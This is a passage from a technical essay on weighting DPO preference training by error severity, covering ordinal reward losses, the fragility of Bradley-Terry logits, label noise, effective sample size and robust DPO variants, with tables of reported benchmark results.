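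For a pair marked "much better," this loss is $-\log\sigma(s - \zeta_3)$, the usual margin loss with a learned margin, and it keeps falling as the difference $s$ grows. For a pair marked "slightly better," the loss is lowest halfway between the first two thresholds, at $s = 1$ in the example, and rises if $s$ grows further. A weight or a margin never penalizes a difference for being too large. In DPO, $s$ would be the scaled gap $\beta\Delta$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the color pair would settle at a gap of 10 if everyone marked it "slightly better," while the child pair's gap could keep growing. Afsharrad and colleagues write out this DPO version but don't test it.

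The researchers still have to set by hand how strongly the method penalizes large thresholds. Without this penalty, if the model already places all the training pairs between the right thresholds, multiplying the rewards and thresholds by the same factor lowers the loss, so both can grow without limit.

They compared their losses with three hand-tuned losses on reward models. One of these, the soft-label loss, treats a grade as a probability, such as 95% for the strongest preference. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested each on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six combinations of model and training data.

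| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Ordinal, symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Ordinal, separate thresholds for each direction | 75.1 | 60.1 |

The symmetric version had the best average on both tests, but it came first in only 7 of the 12 individual comparisons. It led the margin loss by 4.1 points on RewardBench with Llama trained on HelpSteer2, but trailed soft labels by 3.9 with Zephyr trained on the same data.

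Each figure comes from one training run, and another of their experiments suggests that single runs vary by several points. They moved a growing share of the training grades up or down by one level at random. The RewardBench average was 84.3 with the original grades, 80.8 with 75% of them moved and 84.6 with all of them moved. More noise shouldn't raise accuracy, so much of this variation is probably due to chance.

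The ordinal model's clearest advantage is in predicting grades. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The researchers also fitted thresholds to the margin, scaled and soft-label models after training, and the best of these came within one grade 48.7% of the time. That is a weak standard, because 22% of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference are ties and another 33% are slight preferences, so always predicting a tie would come within one grade about 55% of the time.

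The ordinal reward model misranked fewer RewardBench pairs than a plain Bradley-Terry model (282 against 433), and its average error in reward was smaller (0.50 against 3.83). But the penalty on thresholds also keeps all of the ordinal model's rewards small, which would shrink its errors even if it were no more accurate. Dividing each error by the model's typical reward difference would make the comparison fairer.

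Even perfectly fitted thresholds only describe how annotators use the grades. If annotators rarely choose "much better," $\zeta_3$ will be high, whether or not the errors in the pairs they give that grade do much harm.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a related method that grades single responses, which is closer to scoring severity. It gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and can anchor the ratings to labels of good, normal and bad. For severity, it could give the caption that mentions the disputed child a 60% chance of severity 3 and a 40% chance of severity 0, a split that the single score of 1.8 doesn't show.

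### Inferring severity from near-unanimous votes

It might seem possible to avoid grading and recover severity from enough ordinary votes. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show why this is fragile. In the Bradley-Terry model, two preferences determine a third:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(i \succ j) = \operatorname{logit} P(i \succ k) + \operatorname{logit} P(k \succ j).$$

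When a probability is near 0 or 1, a tiny change in it greatly changes its logit. In the paper's example, $P(k \succ j)$ is 0.02 and $P(i \succ k)$ is 0.99 in the data. A model that learns 0.9801 instead of 0.99 predicts that people prefer $i$ to $j$ half the time, while one that learns 0.9999 predicts 99.5% (the paper gives 96%, apparently an arithmetic slip). The paper proves that this sensitivity has no upper limit in any preference model of the same general form.

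Severe errors tend to produce such lopsided votes. Suppose 99% of people prefer the correct bicycle caption to the one with the wrong color, and 99.9% prefer it to the one with the invented child. The model predicts that 91% would choose the wrong color over the invented child. If the 99.9% were 98% instead, the prediction would drop to 33%, making the invented child the milder error. Among 100 voters, about two dissenting votes would cause this reversal, and those could be careless clicks.

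Asking people to compare the two faulty captions directly, or to give graded preferences, avoids the problem. But grades are limited at the top of the scale, where an annotator may rate the correct response "much better" whether the other response invents the child or omits a drug allergy. The ordinal model then has no information about how far apart the two errors are.

### From rubric points to measured harm

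Money is a scale with no top level, and 5 dollars is five times as much as 1 dollar. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, had five annotators state how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, for over 25,000 pairs. In a high-end example, the worse answer to a question about data structures was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the improvement was worth 6.34. In a low-end example, both answers were accurate but one was more informative, and the improvement was worth 0.13. The first improvement was worth about 49 times as much as the second, a ratio far larger than a three-point scale can express.

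One paper proves that no training method that uses only which response won can always find the best model. For example, if a model can either fix a dangerous medical error on one prompt or make small improvements on two others, counting wins favors the small improvements. Such trades happen in real training, since in one DPO run 27% of the validation prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. The paper's DPO variant replaces the logistic loss with $(\beta\Delta - w)^2$, where $w$ is the stated amount by which the winning response is better, so each pair has a target gap.

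On held-out pairs, this variant predicted the stated amounts with 56% less squared error than plain DPO. The comparison favors the variant because it was trained to minimize that error, while plain DPO was not trained on the amounts at all. The annotators didn't actually pay what they stated, and they wouldn't suffer the consequences of a bad answer. The amounts therefore still measure strength of preference, though their spacing is more meaningful than that of labels like "better" and "much better."

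A rubric score measures harm less directly, because most rubrics describe the error and not its effect on the reader. In *ERRORQUAKE*, the top grades are for confidently invented information, so an invented middle name for a minor poet could score higher than a real but wrong dose of a drug. The image rubric grades errors by how much they change a viewer's understanding of the scene. The invented child scores a 3 but does almost no harm to someone who can see from the photograph that no child is there, whereas a blind reader can't check. And if the police are looking for a stolen green bicycle, calling it blue is more harmful than inventing the child.

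The expected harm from an error depends at least on whether the reader notices it, whether they act on it, and how much harm the action does. Researchers could relate severity scores to these factors by planting errors of known severity in otherwise correct descriptions, giving people a task that depends on the descriptions, and recording wrong decisions and time spent on corrections. A control group with correct descriptions would show how many mistakes people make without the planted errors. Complaints and incident reports could add data on rarer and more serious harms, but they mostly cover errors that somebody noticed.

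If such a study found that minor, moderate and major errors did average harm of 1, 4 and 30, weights of 1, 2 and 3 would understate major errors tenfold relative to minor ones. Variation within each level would matter just as much. If some minor errors did more harm than most major ones, as with the stolen bicycle, no three weights would fix the scale, and the grader would need to know what the reader plans to do with the answer.

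## Overfitting and label noise under severity weighting

DPO overfits easily, even when severity scores are accurate. Most preference datasets contain one judgment per pair, and DPO treats that judgment as certain. Severity weighting makes the model fit judgments with higher weights faster, whether they are right or wrong.

### One label per pair

When annotators judge the same pair many times and prefer one response with probability $p$, the best scaled gap is $\operatorname{logit} p$. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that label noise replaces $p$ in this formula with $q$, the share of noisy labels that favor that response. If $p = 0.99$ and a random tenth of the labels are flipped, then $q = 0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.89$, and the best scaled gap falls from 4.6 to 2.1, making the model appropriately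 less confident.

With one label per pair, the share of labels favoring a response is always 0 or 1. No finite reward gap between the two responses then minimizes the loss, and a large enough model can fit every label, including the wrong ones. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that if each response has its own adjustable parameter, any policy that gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response more than zero reaches the minimum. Such a policy could put nearly all its probability on text outside the dataset, an extreme case of likelihood displacement. Real models share parameters between responses, but they have billions of parameters and far fewer pairs, so this case is less artificial than it looks.

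RLHF is less exposed to this problem. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), which summarizes an argument by Azar and colleagues, DPO loses an important source of regularization by removing the separate reward model. Their alternative, identity policy optimization (IPO), uses a squared loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2,$$

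where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. With $\tau = 0.1$, every pair has a target gap of 5, and the loss rises if the gap grows further. A pair weight of 3 pulls the gap toward 5 more strongly but doesn't move the target. To give severe errors a larger gap, a developer has to change the target itself, as Whitfill and Slocum did with stated amounts of money.

The weights still matter when the target is finite. In the three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues, where one parameter can't fit all the comparisons, IPO with unequal counts also ranked the second-best response above the best.

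### Why weights fade in classifiers

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network classified images as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), they had no clear effect. By then the network classified every training image correctly, so it no longer had to trade one class off against the other. The result was much the same when they flipped 5% of the labels, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

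L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton find the L2 result awkward because a weight's influence then depends on the strength of a seemingly unrelated penalty.

Removing images from one class, by contrast, had a lasting effect that weighting the loss did not undo. This suggests that collecting new pairs with severe errors could have a more lasting effect than raising the weight of existing ones. Duplicating existing pairs would not help, since that is equivalent to raising their weight.

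Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading for linear classifiers. If a classifier can separate the data, its direction after $t$ steps differs from its final direction by at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log n + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^*\log t}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $w$ the normalized weights, $M$ a limit on their size and $\gamma^*$ the widest possible separation between the classes. The distribution $p^*$ is concentrated on the examples closest to the boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect the speed of convergence but not the final direction. Convergence is very slow, since halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps.

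Training converges fastest when the weights resemble $p^*$, which is high on the examples that are hardest to separate. Severity weights resemble $p^*$ only if the severe errors are also the hard ones. If the classifier cannot separate the data, the weights permanently change the solution.

### Margins fade too, but temperatures reverse

*Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) compares three changes to the logistic loss: a weight outside it, a number added inside it, and a factor that multiplies the classifier's score. In DPO these correspond to a pair weight, a margin and a per-pair temperature. Kini and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers on separable data, the weight and the added number do not affect the final direction. The factor does, but a larger factor leads to a smaller final separation. Early in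 training, a larger factor instead acts like a larger weight.

A simplified version of DPO follows the same pattern. Suppose that training changes each pair's gap independently, in very small steps. With $z = \beta\Delta$ and time $t$ in suitable units, a pair of weight $w$ follows $dz/dt = w\,\sigma(-z)$, and so

$$z + e^z = 1 + wt.$$

A pair with weight 3 therefore reaches any given gap in a third of the training that an ordinary pair needs. Similar equations hold for a margin and a temperature. The table shows the gap a severe pair has reached when an ordinary pair reaches the gap in the first column. All columns except the last use $\beta = 0.1$.

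| Ordinary pair | Weight 3 | Margin 3 | Temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 23 | 10 |
| 50 | 61 | 80 | 24 |
| 100 | 111 | 130 | 41 |

With a weight, the severe pair's gap ends up larger than the ordinary pair's by $\log 3/\beta \approx 11$, and with a margin, by 30. Both differences become small relative to the gaps. With the higher temperature, the severe pair's gap ends up only a third as large as the ordinary pair's. A rejected-side coefficient above 1 can also leave the severe pair with the smaller gap.

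In a classifier, the effect of a constant lead fades as all the scores grow, because the answer depends only on which score is higher. A language model samples from its probabilities, so a lead of 11 in the gap still changes the odds by a factor of about 59,000 however long training lasts. But if the model already almost never produces the rejected caption, making it even less probable won't visibly change the output.

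The experiments by Kini and colleagues agree only partly with their theorem. They used CIFAR-10 photographs, with up to 100 times as many images in some classes as in others, and Waterbirds, a test in which a picture's background often suggests the wrong type of bird. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| | Plain loss | Weight | Added number | Factor | Added number and factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
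| CIFAR-10, all classes counted equally | 71.9 | 72.6 | 80.8 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 68.1 | – | 70.1 | 75.4 | 76.7 |

On CIFAR-10, weighting barely helped. The additive term did slightly better than the multiplicative factor, even though the theorem predicts that the additive term's effect fades. On Waterbirds, the factor did better, as predicted. The theorem describes the limit of endless training, and training a real network may stop well before that limit.

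### Runs of one to three epochs

DPO runs are usually far too short for the weights' effect to fade. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases. Such training typically lasts three or four epochs, but with extreme weights the share of "paraphrase" answers took over 100 epochs to settle. The severity experiments described earlier ran for one or two epochs. At a gap of 10, the DPO gradient factor has fallen by less than half, so the weights still have most of their effect. Fading is therefore unlikely to explain the small benefits in those experiments.

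Short training runs also limit overfitting, because the model sees each label only once or twice. The risk grows when a developer repeats a small dataset many times. Training only low-rank adapters could make the effect of the severity weights last longer, since a model that can't fit every pair has to keep fitting some at the expense of others.

Training length matters most for methods that adjust the temperature or the rejected-side coefficient. Such a method could improve the model after one epoch and harm it after three. Comparing losses at several points in training would reveal this.

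### Fewer effective pairs and larger steps

Unequal weights make training noisier, even in a short run. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is the number of equally weighted pairs whose average would have the same random error. It equals the actual number of pairs only if all the weights are equal. The last column applies it to the 8,386 pairs that Xiao and colleagues released.

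| Weights | Mean weight | Effective share | Effective pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% at 1, 20% at 3 | 1.4 | 75% | 6,322 |
| 80% at 1, 20% at 10 | 2.8 | 38% | 3,161 |
| 60% at 1, 30% at 2, 10% at 3 | 1.5 | 83% | 6,988 |
| 60% at 1, 30% at 3, 10% at 10 | 2.5 | 47% | 3,941 |

In the second row, the random error of the average gradient is about 63% larger than with equal weights, so a batch of 32 pairs is as precise as about 12 equally weighted pairs. These figures assume independent pairs with equally noisy gradients, so they are only a rough guide for DPO. The rubric's weights of 1, 2 and 3 reduce the effective batch size slightly, but the steeper scale, which might better reflect real harm, reduces it by more than half.

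Statisticians face the same tradeoff when they reweight a sample to represent a different population. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes a common compromise, raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half turns a weight of 10 into 3.2 and raises the effective share in the second row from 38% to 73%. The estimate becomes more stable but biased, because it gives severe errors less emphasis than intended.

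A mean weight above 1 also enlarges the training steps. With plain gradient descent, a mean of 2.8 makes the average step about 2.8 times as large at first, like a higher learning rate, so one epoch moves the model roughly as far as 2.8 epochs of plain DPO. That alone will make the weighted run look better if plain DPO needed more training, or worse if it was about to overfit. The Adam optimizer removes most of this difference, but larger gradients still exceed the size limit set by gradient clipping more often.

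Dividing all weights by their mean, as proposed earlier, avoids this. In the second row, a severe pair then has a weight of 3.57 and every other pair has a weight of 0.36. These normalized weights show that the model learns less from four fifths of its data and more from the rest. Normalizing doesn't change the effective sample size, which depends only on the ratios between weights.

### Flipped pairs with high severity

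A flipped pair records the worse response as chosen. Suppose one child pair is flipped, while similar pairs teach the model not to invent people. The model then learns to favor the better response, so the flipped pair's recorded gap is negative. If that gap is −20, the pair's gradient factor at $\beta = 0.1$ is $0.1 \times \sigma(2) = 0.088$, about seven times the factor of 0.012 for a correctly labeled pair with a gap of +20. With a weight of 3, the flipped pair offsets the gradient from about 22 correctly labeled minor pairs.

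*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO tends to overfit wrong labels because of these strong updates. It adds that a model that has overfitted these labels may then make strong updates on truly ambiguous pairs.

How often a flipped pair gets a high weight depends on where the severity score comes from. If an annotator rejects the correct caption by mistake and a separate grader scores it, its severity should be 0, so a weight of $S$ removes the pair and a weight of $1 + \alpha S$ leaves it at 1. But if one grader supplies both the label and the score, a single mistake can flip the label and also produce a high severity score. A detector that misses a child in the photograph will reject a correct caption that mentions the child and give it a severity of 3. The HSA-DPO pipeline has this weakness because the same detector selects the sentences to rewrite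 and scores them.

People mislabel strong preferences less often, which is the best argument for severity weighting despite label noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose the lower-reward response 27% of the time when the reward difference is 1, but only 4.7% of the time when it is 3. Even with three times the weight, the pair with the larger difference contributes less wrong-label weight on average (0.14 against 0.27). In the translation study described earlier, severity weighting also reduced the share of false alarms.

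Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong, and severe pairs make up 20% of the data and have a weight of 3, while other pairs have a weight of 1. If only 2% of the severe pairs are wrong, weighting reduces the wrong labels' share of the total weight from 10% to 7.7%. If 20% are wrong, the share rises to 12.9%. A developer could check which case applies by having people relabel a few hundred pairs at each severity level. The Bradley-Terry argument applies to mistakes on close calls, not to careless clicks or a grader's systematic errors.

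*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a riskier kind of weight that rises with a pair's current loss. Mild versions worked best. Stronger versions concentrated training on high-loss pairs, which can amplify wrong labels, and made the model's rankings worse even when the labels were clean. Severity weights aren't based on loss, but they multiply a DPO gradient that is already largest for high-loss pairs.

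### Limiting the influence of suspect pairs

In robust statistics, a method is called redescending if an observation's influence falls back to zero when it contradicts the rest of the data strongly enough. Plain DPO does the opposite, because the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ rises toward 1 as the contradiction grows. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that none of the existing alignment methods they considered is redescending and propose a loss that is. Two other methods also lower the influence of doubtful labels. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-PO*, weight each pair by the inferred probability that its label is correct. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, penalize the model's overconfidence when the preference signal is weak.

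Reliability-weighted DPO, published in October 2026, estimates a reliability $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each pair during training. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, model the probability of the recorded label as

$$w_i\,\sigma(\beta\Delta) + (1 - w_i)\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

A reliability of 1 gives a preference pair its plain DPO loss, 0.5 makes the pair uninformative, and 0 reverses its label. The method first trains with plain DPO. It then divides each scaled gap by a robust measure of the gaps' spread and lowers the reliability of pairs whose labels clearly conflict with the model's preferences. A penalty keeps the reliability of all other pairs at exactly 1.

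With the settings used for the language model, a pair contradicted by two units of spread gets a reliability of about 0.66 in the first round. If the pair's scaled gap is also −2, that reliability reduces its push on the gap by about 90%. The flipped child pair would then push about as hard as a correct pair does, before any severity weight is applied.

Luo and colleagues randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on them. They used a reward model to compare each trained model with one trained by plain DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the two are equally good. PLC-DPO, a recent method, mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label.

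| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| DPO corrected for the known flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The win rate of plain DPO falls steeply as more labels are flipped, while the last two methods still perform well at every flip rate. Repairing the labels can't fully explain this. Reliability weighting lowered the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, and at least half of the pairs it flagged had not been flipped. It also beat plain DPO without artificial flips. Part of the benefit may come from down-weighting errors in the original dataset, or from training less strongly on hard pairs in general.

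Having only one label per pair limits what any such method can detect. Luo and colleagues show that even with perfect knowledge of people's preferences, and with flipped and correct labels equally likely, a test for flips errs with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the true scaled gap. That probability is 27% at $d = 1$ and 0.7% at $d = 5$. Severe errors should be easier to check in this respect because their true gaps tend to be large. In simulations with flips only on clear-cut pairs, the method caught 95% of the flips and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the correct pairs. But they used a simple linear model of the right form, and a language model's gaps are much less informative.

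Reliability weighting also conflicts with the purpose of severity weighting. When the model strongly prefers the rejected response, the pair may be mislabeled, or it may show a serious error that the model keeps making. In the language-model experiment, 11 to 13% of the correctly labeled pairs lost weight. Multiplying severity by reliability would protect against some flipped labels, but it would also weaken training on the most persistent errors. It would be better to have a person check the pairs with high severity and low reliability.

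*CompassDPO* (2026) uses a soft form of winsorizing, which pulls extreme values in toward a less extreme limit. It reduces the contribution of pairs with unusually high losses and partly redirects updates that conflict with the preferences the model has learned so far. In tests on safety preferences with four models, it was more robust than plain DPO, especially when some labels were flipped.

Winsorizing, which caps extreme losses, can cancel the emphasis on severe errors if it is applied after severity weighting. At the start of training, a correctly labeled pair with weight 3 has a loss of $3 \times 0.693 = 2.08$. A pair with a flipped label, weight 1 and a scaled gap of −2 has a loss of 2.13, so a cap on the weighted loss would treat the two almost alike. Capping the loss before multiplying by severity avoids this. Capping the severity weight itself is a simpler safeguard. *TUR-DPO* (2026),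 which weights pairs by uncertainty, likewise relies on clipped weights and a well-calibrated judge to limit the damage from mislabeled hard pairs.

### Confidence after DPO

A model that overfits its preference data may also become overconfident in its answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) argues that DPO encourages overconfidence because it fits the probability that people prefer a response, not the probability that the response is correct. Xie, Liu and Yao trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO, and measured each version's confidence on seven tasks. AUROC is the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy.

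| | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that DPO makes a model's confidence less reliable, but only one of their two measures got worse. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell slightly, while calibration error improved. They attribute the improvement to higher accuracy, which brings an overconfident model's accuracy closer to its stated confidence. Almost all of the drop in AUROC came from GSM8K, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629, and the average over the other six tasks hardly changed. The evidence that DPO does worse than supervised fine-tuning is much stronger than the evidence that it harms the original model.

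This experiment tested only plain DPO, and the comparisons of severity-aware losses described earlier measured errors and preferences, not confidence. Severity weighting could worsen overconfidence by widening the gaps on severe pairs faster, or it could help if the model is confidently wrong on those pairs. A test would need to measure confidence separately for answers with minor and major errors, since an average over all answers could hide an increase in confidence on the worst mistakes.
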